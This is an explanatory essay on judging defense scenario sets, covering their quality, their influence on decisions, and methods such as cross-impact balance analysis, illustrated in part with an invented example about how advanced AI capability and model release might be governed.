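# Judging Defense Scenario Sets: Quality, Influence on Decisions, and the Case of Advanced AI

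## Defense scenario sets and the two questions asked of them

A defense scenario set is a group of written accounts of how the future might go. A defense ministry or think tank prepares it so that officials can test their plans against more than one future. One account might describe a blockade of Taiwan in 2035, and another a quiet decade in which defense budgets shrink. Ministries use these sets when choosing what to buy, because a warship ordered this year may serve for thirty years and nobody knows which wars it will be used in. The practice is about a century old, and think tanks have recently extended it to advanced AI. Anyone who commissions, reads or pays for a scenario set has reason to ask whether it is any good and whether it changes the institution's decisions.

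### Scenarios, forecasts and war plans

A scenario is a described course of events, or a described future state, that people use to test plans and do not offer as a forecast. A scenario set is several scenarios built for use together on one question. Writers in the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word "scenario" means. To check this, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the literature, kept the 77 that were real definitions, and tallied the words. They found wide agreement that scenarios concern the future and the outside forces that a planner does not control, take the form of a story or description, should be possible and plausible, and come in sets whose members differ in ways that matter. The tally measures usage, mostly within a single school of scenario writing,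 so it shows what people mean by the word but not what makes a scenario useful.

A set of scenarios is useful in practice because planners who work from only one tend to build for that one. The Perry World House essay *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* warns that planners who focus on a particular near-term war over Taiwan may miss longer-term chances to shift the military balance.

Spaniol and Rowland discarded negative definitions, so their count leaves out the contrast that matters most to a defense planner, between scenarios and forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stated in a 2014 glossary, reproduced on the energy modelers' wiki openmod, that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". If a forecaster puts the chance of a blockade by 2030 at 10 percent, events will help to score that claim. A blockade scenario includes no such claim, so a peaceful 2030 would not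 make it wrong. It is useful if working through it reveals, say, that fuel stocks run out in the second week. Defense officials have good reason to want a tool of this kind. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, liked to say of American predictions about the next war, "We have never once gotten it right," as Michael Fitzsimmons records in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, a 2019 monograph for the U.S. Army War College.

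An operational war plan tells commanders how to use the forces they have against the threats they face now, while scenario planners look several years or even decades ahead and ask what forces there should be. American law separates the two. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, as it stood before the amendments of December 2025, required each national defense strategy to state its "assumed force planning scenarios and constructs". It left war plans to a separate guidance document on how to divide up "limited existing forces and resources". The distinction is harder to maintain inside the Pentagon, where senior officials deal with current operations and war plans all the time but with future scenarios a few times a year, and many of them trust the war plans more.

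### Where defense scenarios came from

American practice goes back to the color plans of the early twentieth century, in which the forerunner of today's Joint Staff worked through possible wars with Japan (War Plan Orange), Germany (Black) and the United Kingdom (Red). By the modern distinction, these were part war plan and part scenario. The word "scenario" came later, when Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, took it up after Hollywood had dropped it in favor of "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word and that Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968), drawn from RAND's course for officers and officials, still listed the "analytic scenario" among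 relatively new techniques. Companies later adopted the method too. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* dates Kahn's time at RAND to 1948–1961 and Pierre Wack's at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, the best-known corporate user, to 1971–1982. *Scenario planning*, by the research institute SRI, names ARCO and DuPont among the other large firms that used SRI's version. The Pentagon attached illustrative scenarios to its planning guidance in the 1990s and set up a joint process for producing them in 2002.

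### From scenarios to the size of a force

Most defense scenarios are used for force planning, which means deciding the size, composition and equipment of future armed forces. A ministry cannot discuss dozens of scenarios in every budget meeting, so it condenses them into a force-planning construct, which is a short statement of which conflicts, and how many at once, the military must be able to handle. The standard American example comes from the Clinton administration's 1993 Bottom-Up Review, which called for a military able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time.

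Invented numbers can show the arithmetic behind such a sentence. Suppose planners write one scenario for a war in the Persian Gulf and one for a war in Korea, and estimate that each would take five army divisions. Under a one-war construct the army needs five divisions. Under a two-war construct it needs ten, less any units that could finish in the first war and move to the second, so a few words in a strategy document can double the size of the army that planners can justify. The assumed gap between the wars also has a large effect on cost, because many units could serve twice if the gap were six months, but hardly any could if it were two weeks.

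Those words still change. The January 2026 strategy still considers two conflicts but assigns the second to allies, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). But a construct does not provide funding by itself. Hoffman (2025), who has four decades of experience in Pentagon planning, expects in *The Next National Defense Strategy* that a new two-war standard would more likely produce a large force with only about 70 percent of the people and modern equipment it needed.

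### Quality and decision impact

The quality of a set is a matter of how it is built. Five criteria cover most of what critics look for:

- plausibility, the judgment that a scenario could happen for stated reasons;
- internal consistency, the absence of conflict among the parts of one scenario;
- challenge to assumptions, the degree to which the set contradicts beliefs on which current plans depend;
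- coverage, or how much of the range of futures that matter for the decision the set includes;
- decision relevance, which a set has when the best choice differs from one scenario to another.

Decision impact is the difference between what the institution decided and what it would have decided without the scenarios.

The two-war standard suggests that a scenario set can influence decisions even when its quality is poor. The standard had a sensible rationale, since a country that can fight only one war is exposed everywhere else while it fights. But by the end of the 1990s, as the U.S. Army War College monograph recounts, the Pentagon was deriving its requirements mostly from a single pairing, Iraq and North Korea, with little allowance for other kinds of war or for different assumptions within those two. That is weak coverage, yet the pairing was a basis for the budget of the world's most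 expensive military. Hoffman quotes a panel, set up by Congress in 1997, that worried the construct had become "a means of justifying the current force structure".

NASA offers a case of the opposite kind. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarize a study by González and Heracleous of the Johnson Space Center, which had long dominated American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and planners picked a team from outside the leadership to write scenarios for it. One of the team's three scenarios recast the center as an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected all three. Many thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and they wrote their own alternatives, which kept the center's traditional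 role. The set did well on challenge to assumptions, because it questioned the belief on which the center's plans rested, but it did not persuade the leaders. Companies have since flown astronauts, but the scenarios would have been good even if the companies had failed, because the leaders would still have gained from asking in 2006 what they would do if the companies succeeded.

### Five steps of impact

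Between "ignored" and "decisive" there is a lot of room, and people who credit a scenario set with influence seldom specify how much they mean. A ladder of five steps helps:

1. Officials read the set.
2. They cite it.
3. They use it in deliberation.
4. It changes the choice.
5. The changed choice turns out better.

The lower steps are easy to observe and easy to reach without much thought. A US defense secretary who complies with the statute reaches the second step automatically, because the strategy has to name its scenarios whether or not anyone weighed them. Companies under disclosure rules behave similarly. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study by Wade and others of the climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail on how the scenarios informed strategy, and only some could point to concrete shifts in investment, business model or risk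 management. Showing that a scenario set reached the third step takes better evidence, such as minutes, participants' accounts or a wargame that used the scenario.

The ladder ranks claims by strength, but events need not happen in that order. Leaders at the Johnson Space Center rejected the scenarios, then over the following years adopted the integrator idea, formed alliances with industry and created a post of chief technologist. González and Heracleous credit the scenario work for these changes, and their lead researcher had more than thirty years of experience inside the agency to draw on. But commercial spaceflight was growing over the same years and might have led the center to seek partners even without the scenarios.

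The fifth step is mostly out of reach in defense. A sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and a poor one may have no visible consequences as long as peace lasts. Much of what a military buys is meant to prevent wars, and when a war doesn't happen, there is little evidence of what prevented it.

### Why the fourth step needs a counterfactual

Suppose a ministry reads a scenario in which missiles destroy its aircraft on the ground, and a year later it pays for hardened shelters. The scenario may have changed minds. Or the air force may have wanted shelters all along and found the scenario useful, or a real missile attack elsewhere that year may have persuaded everyone. The visible record is the same in all three cases, but the scenario had decision impact only in the first. Telling them apart requires estimating what the ministry would have done without the scenario, which nobody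 can observe. Scenarios can also have impact by preventing a change. The two-war standard had a large impact if it saved divisions that Congress would otherwise have cut, but none if the services would have kept those divisions anyway.

Three kinds of evidence help show what would have been decided without the scenarios. One is a preference recorded before decision-makers saw them, such as a dated budget request or a vote at the start of a workshop. If last year's request already included the shelters, the scenario was not the original reason for them. This check matters a great deal in defense, where people often suspect, with some support, that scenarios are used to justify decisions already made. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, argues that successive defense reviews after 1993 added new missions to the old regional-war scenarios, and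 that these additions let the services justify programs they already had. However, a recorded preference cannot show why someone later changed their mind, because other things may have happened between the recording and the decision.

Drafts, minutes and tasking memos can show where an idea entered a decision or dropped out of it. For example, the U.S. Army War College monograph reports that in 2011 the Pentagon's draft planning guidance referred to the department's joint scenarios, but the final edit removed every reference. Someone with only the published text would not know the references had existed. Citations alone are poor evidence of whether a scenario had influence, since an official can cite one that made no difference or learn a good deal from one without citing it. The evidence is more convincing when an option or a number appears first in the scenario work and later in the decision,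 with no other obvious source.

The remaining kind is a comparison group of people or institutions that faced the same choice without the scenarios. It guards best against outside events, because an event such as a real missile attack would affect both groups, and the remaining difference between them is a fair estimate of the scenarios' effect. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, but a defense ministry makes one budget at a time under one set of leaders, so historians have to compare one secretary's tenure with another's. Laurence Lynn and Richard Smith, whose work Fitzsimmons cites, compared Robert McNamara, who built Pentagon decisions around centralized formal analysis in the 1960s, with Melvin Laird, who followed a very different approach under President Nixon. They found that both men gained similar, limited influence over weapons programs, and that personal effort on particular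 decisions mattered far more than the method. The comparison is loose, since the two men served different presidents, and it concerns formal analysis in general rather than scenarios specifically. CSBA reached a compatible view of the reviews after 1993, concluding that real operations and budget cuts, rather than new force-planning policies, appear to have driven the largest changes in what the Pentagon could do.

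## Plausibility and internal consistency

Readers can judge plausibility and internal consistency from the scenarios themselves, before any official has used them. A scenario must be consistent to be plausible, but consistency is not enough. If a navy doubles its fleet in one paragraph and halves its shipbuilding budget in the next, without explanation, the scenario cannot happen as written, however good the evidence for each change. By contrast, a scenario in which Spain and Portugal go to war in 2030 might contain no contradictions and still give a planner no reason to think it could happen.

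### Plausible but improbable

Some researchers doubt that calling a scenario plausible differs from giving it a probability. Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, wrote in 2008 that the only sensible reading of "plausible" they could find was a judgment of how likely one scenario is relative to another. On their view, an author who calls a scenario plausible but declines to say how probable it is is only being vague.

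Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, defend the distinction. For them a scenario is plausible if there is enough evidence that things of its kind can occur, and they sort that evidence into six "indications", from weakest to strongest:

1. Theory or early warning signs suggest that it could occur.
2. It happened in the past, under different conditions.
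3. It is happening somewhere else now, under different conditions.
4. It is happening somewhere else now, under similar conditions.
5. It happened in the same place in the past, under similar conditions.
6. It is already happening in the same place, so the scenario only extends a trend.

Their example is the fall of Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president, in 2011. It was improbable beforehand, but similar regimes had fallen in comparable circumstances, so a planner could have defended it as plausible without claiming it was likely.

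The article grades a scenario by grading each of its elements. If one element fails even the weakest indication, the whole scenario is implausible. A "highly plausible" scenario should have a majority of its elements at the sixth indication. The article applies this method to Phoenix Overwhelmed, a scenario in which living conditions in the Arizona city have badly deteriorated by 2050. A rise of 3 to 5 degrees Fahrenheit in the city's excess heat reached the sixth indication because Phoenix has been warming since the 1970s. A city government that makes sustainability a high priority reached only the fourth, based on the examples of Denver and Austin. All the elements reached at least the fourth indication and half reached the sixth. The article rated the scenario highly plausible, although its own rule requires a majority. Two of its four authors had also worked on the scenarios they were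 grading. The exercise is useful because outsiders can see these details and object to them.

The ranking is awkward for defense because it gives the highest grade to whatever is already happening. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would reach only the second or third indication, because navies have blockaded other places under other conditions, while another decade of slow growth in the defense budget might reach the sixth. A planner who kept only the high-scoring elements would end up with a set of extrapolations. Wiek and colleagues recognize this danger and say that a weak indication is enough to justify including an element, and that the weakly supported ones may be the most interesting. The indications therefore work better as a minimum requirement for including elements than as a way to rank them. Plausibility also depends on who is judging it. Keeler (2014), in *Quenching Our Thirst for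 Future Knowledge*, a dissertation on Phoenix's water that reprints the article, complains that scenario writers seldom consider to whom their futures are plausible.

Probability and plausibility also serve different decisions. When Hurricane Sandy approached the American East Coast in October 2012, forecasters predicted a few days ahead where it would hit, and officials sent people and money there. A set of merely plausible tracks would have helped them little. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency had spent the years after Hurricane Katrina working through disasters that were individually improbable, and Wiek and colleagues credit that work for its quick response to Sandy. This is a guess, since they offer no comparison with an agency that had skipped the work. But they are right on the narrower point that an agency that screened its long-range scenarios by likelihood would have excluded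 this storm.

### Why a fuller story feels likelier

Good scenario writers give causes, which make a story more convincing but less likely. Suppose a scenario about a Baltic crisis has five steps: a disputed election, riots, a cyberattack on the power grid, a troop buildup and the seizure of a border town. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8, given that all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each one plausible, but the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Adding a sixth step at 0.8 would probably make the story read better, but it would lower the probability to about 0.26.

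Professional forecasters can also judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, since every future that contains both contains the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for both events and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone, a statistically significant difference. A second pair of forecasts showed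 the same pattern with a smaller gap. The mean estimate for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption was 0.22 percent alone and 0.36 percent when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory estimates. The test shows that the group given the fuller description made higher estimates, but not that an analyst who saw both versions side by side would rank them wrongly. A minister reading a scenario is in the forecasters' position, though, because nobody provides a stripped-down version for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

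In another of their experiments, small changes to the question greatly reduced errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. The error rate fell to 25 percent when the researchers asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The experiment did not involve war scenarios, but officials could easily use the same method. An official can estimate how likely the outcome is before reading the scenario, then estimate how many of 100 such crises would get past each step.

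### Whether to attach probabilities

Readers judge how likely a scenario is even when its authors don't, and the Istanbul result suggests that they will overestimate the likelihood of a vivid one. This is a reason to state a probability that others can dispute. Another reason is that spending decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose hardened aircraft shelters cost $1 billion and would save $10 billion worth of aircraft in a missile attack. Other things being equal, they are worth buying if the chance of an attack during their lifetime is above 10 percent. A ministry that rejects them as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it says in its scenario documents that it takes no view on likelihood.

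However, nobody has good numbers for the questions that force planners ask. Wiek and colleagues note that probabilities work best for simple systems over short periods, with plenty of feedback to correct the forecaster. Those conditions do not hold for a thirty-year fleet plan. A low number can also mislead. An official who sees "3 percent" may stop reading, though a 3 percent chance of war between nuclear powers is a very good reason to prepare. Pentagon officials have themselves disagreed about how likely a scenario must be to deserve attention. Finally, no detailed scenario will come true in every particular, so its literal probability is close to zero. A useful estimate has to refer to something broader, such as any blockade of Taiwan before 2035, of which the written scenario is one version.

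Kahneman had tried the numerical approach on a real decision seven years before Istanbul. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe a report they prepared for Israel's foreign minister while Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was trying to broker an agreement with Egypt. They and their colleagues listed 22 events that might seriously worry an Israeli leader, such as all-out war with Syria or the loss of Iranian oil. Trained interviewers then asked 19 intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff how probable each event would be if the talks succeeded, and how probable if they failed in any of four ways. The interviews averaged three hours. The report, which was less than 2,000 words long, listed 12 events whose probability did not depend on the talks, and found that the most significant consequence of failure was a higher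 chance of war.

The report's readers hardly cared about its probabilities. The ministry's director-general, told how much a failure would raise the probability of war with Syria, answered, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." This was shocking to a decision analyst, because even a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is enormous. The minister politely called the probabilities "interesting" but said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder.

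Both sides of the dispute can cite this story. The quantified estimates did not influence their intended readers, and Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis as a result. Lanir was shaken by how hard the experts found it to give conditional probabilities. But the surprises that helped the minister came out of interviews organized around those same questions, and an essay might have buried them. The case can't settle much, because it involved one report with two readers and its designers wrote it up three decades later. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) argues against treating the two ideas as an either/or choice, and the shelter example suggests one way to avoid it. The ministry only needs to know whether the probability of an attack is above or below 10 percent, which is easier to argue about than an exact figure and keeps attention on the decision.

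### How cross-impact balance analysis works

Internal consistency is easier to judge than plausibility when a scenario contains only two or three developments. With ten, each affecting several others, a reader can no longer keep track of them all. Most scenario writers rely on a feeling that the developments fit together. A common formal check is to consider whether each pair can coexist, but many inconsistent scenarios pass because few pairs are strictly impossible.

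Cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB, is stricter. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a German researcher, published it in 2006. It asks whether the influences inside a scenario, added up, support each part of it. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. List the factors that matter and the states each could take.
2. For each state of each factor, judge how strongly it promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, score the judgment (commonly from −3 to +3) and write down the reason.
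3. Take a possible scenario, meaning one state for each factor, and add up the scores that each factor receives from the others.
4. Keep the scenario if, for every factor, the state it contains scores at least as high as any alternative state of that factor. Repeat for all the other combinations.

The scores can come from workshops, published research or the analyst's own estimates, as the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains.

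An invented example with three factors shows the arithmetic. Factor A is advanced AI capability, which is either concentrated in a few developers (A1) or spread among many (A2). Factor B is an international agreement to verify what developers are doing, which either exists (B1) or does not (B2). Factor C is the open release of models for anyone to download, which is either restricted (C1) or common (C2). Because each factor has only two states, each influence needs only one score. A positive score means the influence pushes the receiving factor toward its state 1, and a negative score means it pushes the factor toward state 2.

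| If this is the case | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, capability concentrated | – | +2 | +1 |
| A2, capability spread | – | −2 | −2 |
| B1, agreement | +1 | – | +2 |
| B2, no agreement | 0 | – | −1 |
| C1, release restricted | +2 | +1 | – |
| C2, release common | −3 | −1 | – |

Every score needs a reason. The +2 in the first row might be based on the belief that inspectors can keep track of a handful of developers, which makes an agreement easier to reach, and the −3 in the last row on the belief that capability cannot stay concentrated for long if anyone can download the best models.

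Three factors with two states each make eight possible scenarios. Take the one with concentrated capability, no agreement and restricted release (A1-B2-C1). Factor B receives +2 from A1 and +1 from C1, a total of +3 in favor of an agreement. The scenario says there is no agreement, so it fails. The full results are:

| Scenario | Total push on A | Total push on B | Total push on C | Factors pushed against their state |
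|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B1-C1 | +3 | +3 | +3 | none |
| A1-B1-C2 | −2 | +1 | +3 | A, C |
| A1-B2-C1 | +2 | +3 | 0 | B |
| A1-B2-C2 | −3 | +1 | 0 | A, B |
| A2-B1-C1 | +3 | −1 | 0 | A, B |
| A2-B1-C2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | B |
| A2-B2-C1 | +2 | −1 | −3 | A, C |
| A2-B2-C2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | none |

Only two of the eight combinations remain. In one, a few developers accept inspection and keep their models closed. In the other, many developers release models freely and there is no verification. All eight would probably have passed the pairwise check, because no two of these states rule each other out.

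Larger systems can also have very few consistent scenarios. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) works through an example with five factors of three states each, in which only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. Two of the factors are the opinions of Tom and Ray, which are correlated in the consistent scenarios even though neither directly influences the other. An author relying on intuition could easily miss this link because it runs through other people.

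An analyst can also repair a failed scenario by changing whichever factor is in the wrong state and checking again. One repair often causes a new conflict elsewhere, and the order of repairs can change the result. In A1-B1-C2, for example, capability is concentrated, an agreement is in place and open release is common. Given the other factors, capability and release are both in the wrong state. If release changes first, the result is A1-B1-C1, which is consistent. If capability spreads first, the agreement loses its support and collapses, and the process ends at A2-B2-C2, which differs from A1-B1-C1 on every factor.

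This is a reason to keep some inconsistent scenarios. Some researchers who study large social transitions object to the consistency requirement because change often begins with contradictions, and a defense planner may care more about an unstable period than about the stable periods before and after it. Presenting A1-B1-C2 as a durable state of affairs for 2040 would be a mistake, but the scenario could be the most useful of the eight as a description of a difficult two years.

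### Consistent with whose beliefs?

Now suppose a second group of analysts thinks that governments whose companies dominate AI would refuse inspection to protect their advantage. These analysts change the push of A1 on B from +2 to −2 and leave the other numbers unchanged.

The world with concentrated capability, an agreement and restricted release now fails, because the push on B drops from +3 to −1. The same world without the agreement (A1-B2-C1) passes instead, and A2-B2-C2 passes as before. No consistent scenario now contains a verification agreement, because concentrated and spread capability each count 2 against it and restricted release adds back only 1. One disputed judgment has thus removed AI arms control from the entire set, and a reader who saw only the finished stories would not know this.

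The new survivor, A1-B2-C1, is fragile as well. Its pushes on open release sum to zero, and it passes only because the method counts a tie as consistent. If the analysts also thought that the absence of an agreement pushed a little harder toward open release (−2 rather than −1), this scenario would fail too, leaving only A2-B2-C2.

So CIB tests whether a story is consistent with its authors' beliefs, but it cannot test whether those beliefs are correct. Both groups could truthfully tell a minister that their scenarios had passed a rigorous consistency test. Passing also does not make a scenario probable. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026), which extends the method to cover shocks and extreme events, warns that consistency in this sense is unrelated to a probability distribution over scenarios, and describes the extended version as expert judgment on "a thin cross-impact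 scaffold".

Analysts can find out how much depends on each belief. Changing one cell by hand, as above, is a simple sensitivity analysis. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* automates the idea by adding random disturbances to the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) similarly uses many randomized runs covering 2025 to 2050 to test whether consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from what the experts said. It also uses AI to simulate the experts. That could make it easier to fill in the same table many times from different points of view, but the scenarios would then be consistent with a model's output, and someone would still have to check whether that output was right.

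Even a check against the scenario writers' own beliefs can reveal many flaws. The best-known case concerns the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000, which climate researchers used very widely. In 2012, *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, by Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler, scored them with CIB and found that they varied widely in internal consistency and that the set lacked several fully consistent scenarios. Schweizer and Kriegler had to reconstruct the influences between factors after the fact, so their findings depend partly on the quality of that reconstruction. But the omissions are worrying, because the original set was the work of experts who had thought hard about the subject. Basing a scenario on a numerical model doesn't guarantee consistency either, because the model's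 figures can agree with one another while the assumptions behind them conflict. For this reason, *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, by Song, Zhang and Lu, proposes CIB as a first screen for energy scenarios.

### Whether outsiders can follow the work

Readers need to see the table if so much can depend on one of its cells. Traceability is the degree to which a reader can follow how the authors made their scenarios. It matters most to people who had no part in the work, including nearly every official who receives a defense scenario set. CIB is appealing partly because it forces authors to record what they assumed and why.

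Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, examined whether this works in practice, using two projects that combined CIB with computer simulation. One produced background scenarios for a group of environmental models of Germany in 2030, as a demonstration for the country's federal environment agency. The other produced four scenarios of water management in Lima, Peru, in 2040. Kosow observed both projects, reviewed their documents and interviewed 32 people, including modelers, scenario writers and outside stakeholders, then rated traceability on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

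| What a reader might want to trace | Germany 2030 | Lima water |
|---|---|---|
| Which future developments the authors considered | 5 | 5 |
| How the authors thought these affect one another | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts |
| Why each scenario has the parts it has | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts |
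| Why the authors chose this set of scenarios and not another | 3, for experts only | 1, for the project's own experts only |

Outsiders could see what the authors had considered but not how they thought it fitted together, which determined the outcome of the verification agreement in the example. Both projects recorded these judgments, but they were hidden again once the authors turned the tables into stories and model inputs. Even some of the projects' own modelers had trouble following the parts they had not worked on.

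The scenarios did better on internal consistency. On a similar scale, Kosow gave the German set 6 and the Lima set 5. Lima lost a point because, near the end, the team abandoned the CIB result for one of the four to keep the support of the group developing the scenarios. The match between the CIB table and the water simulator scored only 2, because the team had compared them selectively and never fully reconciled them. Lima's stories and numbers therefore agreed on the surface but rested on different assumptions, and a reader of the final product would have had little chance of noticing.

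These are one researcher's ratings of two projects, though two people familiar with each project checked the account of it, and the German case was only a demonstration. Still, the gap between experts and outsiders is large enough, and similar enough in the two cases, to take seriously. It suggests that a ministry that commissions scenarios should ask for the table of judgments and the reasons for them along with the stories, and should have someone on staff who can read them. Demand for this may be weak, since most of the people Kosow interviewed, including the modelers, had not thought much about traceability or consistency. Kosow suspects that they judged the scenarios by other, more practical standards.

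## Challenge to assumptions, coverage and decision relevance

A plausible, consistent scenario can still be useless to a ministry if everything in it suits the ministry's existing plan. A reader therefore needs to know the plan as well as the scenarios to judge a set on challenge to assumptions, coverage and decision relevance.

One invented case will do for all three criteria. A ministry plans to fight its next war with a small force flying from two allied air bases, and a think tank gives it four scenarios. Border Clash and Naval Standoff are brief crises that build up slowly. In Sudden Blockade, an enemy closes the country's main sea route at two days' notice and keeps it closed for months. In Closed Bases, a long war follows a slow buildup, and the allies refuse to let the ministry's aircraft take off. The plan depends on five beliefs:

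| Belief behind the plan | Border Clash | Naval Standoff | Sudden Blockade | Closed Bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies will open their bases | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| There will be two weeks' warning | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| The fighting will end within 30 days | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Satellites will keep working | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| The services will find enough recruits | holds | holds | holds | holds |

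We measure challenge by counting how many of the ministry's beliefs fail in at least one scenario. Here, three out of five do. The think tank could drop both Border Clash and Naval Standoff without lowering the count. No scenario covers satellites or recruits, so this set will not help the ministry find out if it is wrong about either.

### Finding the beliefs behind a plan

Counting is easy once somebody has written the list, but institutions seldom write down what they take for granted. RAND developed a procedure for this while helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead at how the Army would fight. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set it out in five steps, and RAND researchers have since used it for scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.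 The steps are:

1. List the plan's assumptions, which are the claims about the future that it rests on, whether or not anyone has stated them.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change a great deal if they were false) and vulnerable (some plausible event within the planning period could make them false).
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening.
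4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true or, occasionally, to make it fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the institution for the failure of the assumption. RAND recommends finding these by writing a scenario in which it has already failed.

If a plan assumes that allies will open their bases, a signpost might be a large opposition party in the host country coming out against foreign aircraft. Signing an access treaty would be a shaping action. Lengthening a runway at home would be a hedge, because it would make losing the allied bases less serious but no less likely.

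The term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which expanded on the report. By RAND's definition, the Army's assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces was not load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to do so, because its operations would have changed little if it had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the whole concept for future battles depended on them.

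For Army 21, the RAND team read the Army's draft concept of September 1990, interviewed its writers and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. To find events that might break these assumptions, the team asked 16 experts, many of them Army officers, to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's new missions. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, and the team hoped that hiding the intervening decades would stop them from simply extending current trends. Fourteen experts finished all three rounds. The team matched their questions to the assumptions and built scenarios on four of the pairs. In one, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's police officer. In another, new countermeasures defeat American long-range weapons.

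Four out of 23 may be a better score for challenge than it looks, because the number of load-bearing assumptions was probably well below 23. Of the nine sample assumptions that the report lists, Dewar and colleagues thought in retrospect that only the implicit ones were arguably important. Such counts should leave out trivial beliefs, or authors could raise their score by breaking beliefs that no plan depends on. The RAND team also paired events with assumptions through discussion, without a systematic procedure, so a different team might have matched a different four.

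Signposts were much easier to find for technology than for politics. A rival has to demonstrate and field a weapon that defeats American missiles, and others can see this happen. A workshop on the United Nations scenario tried hard to find a single event that would clearly signal the change but failed, because each peacekeeping mission could be a one-off.

Implicit assumptions are the hardest to identify and often the most valuable to find. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to assume that an unusually long boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to examine some downturns, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Other assumptions go unstated because stating them would be awkward. For example, the Army's concept assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. RAND took no position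 on whether such beliefs should stay suppressed, but advised planners to review them occasionally, in private if necessary. A think tank that depends on a ministry for contracts has a reason to avoid stating such beliefs, so a reader should check whether the list of assumptions includes any the client would dislike seeing in print.

The method also needs a real plan to work on. RAND got disappointing results when it applied the method to an early version of the Army's modernization list, which ranked everything worth buying without any cost limit. Because the Army had given nothing up, the list revealed hardly anything about what the Army expected. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had a similar problem with Force XXI, the Army's plan for the next century, which was still incomplete. They added a step that tried to connect the plan's assumptions about the future with its recommended actions.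 A ministry that has not yet made hard choices will learn little from counting broken assumptions.

### Why more scenarios may add little coverage

The four invented scenarios vary in whether there is warning, whether the bases are open, and whether the fighting is brief. These conditions allow eight combinations, but the scenarios cover only three, because Border Clash and Naval Standoff have the same warning and base access, and the fighting is brief in both. If the think tank wrote ten more border clashes, lasting from 3 to 30 days, it would have fourteen scenarios but still cover only three combinations. The report would look thorough, but the ministry's plan would work in all ten new scenarios.

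No scenario combines short warning with closed bases, which might be the worst case for this plan. Planners can leave a combination empty if it could not happen, falls outside the ministry's job or would lead the ministry to the same choice as an existing scenario. Other empty combinations matter a good deal, because planners often use a set to claim that a force is robust. Tagarev and Ivanova distinguish planning dominated by one scenario from planning against a selected set, in which planners look for capabilities that can meet every challenge in the set. A force with those capabilities is robust against those challenges, but how far that robustness extends to other wars depends on what the set covers.

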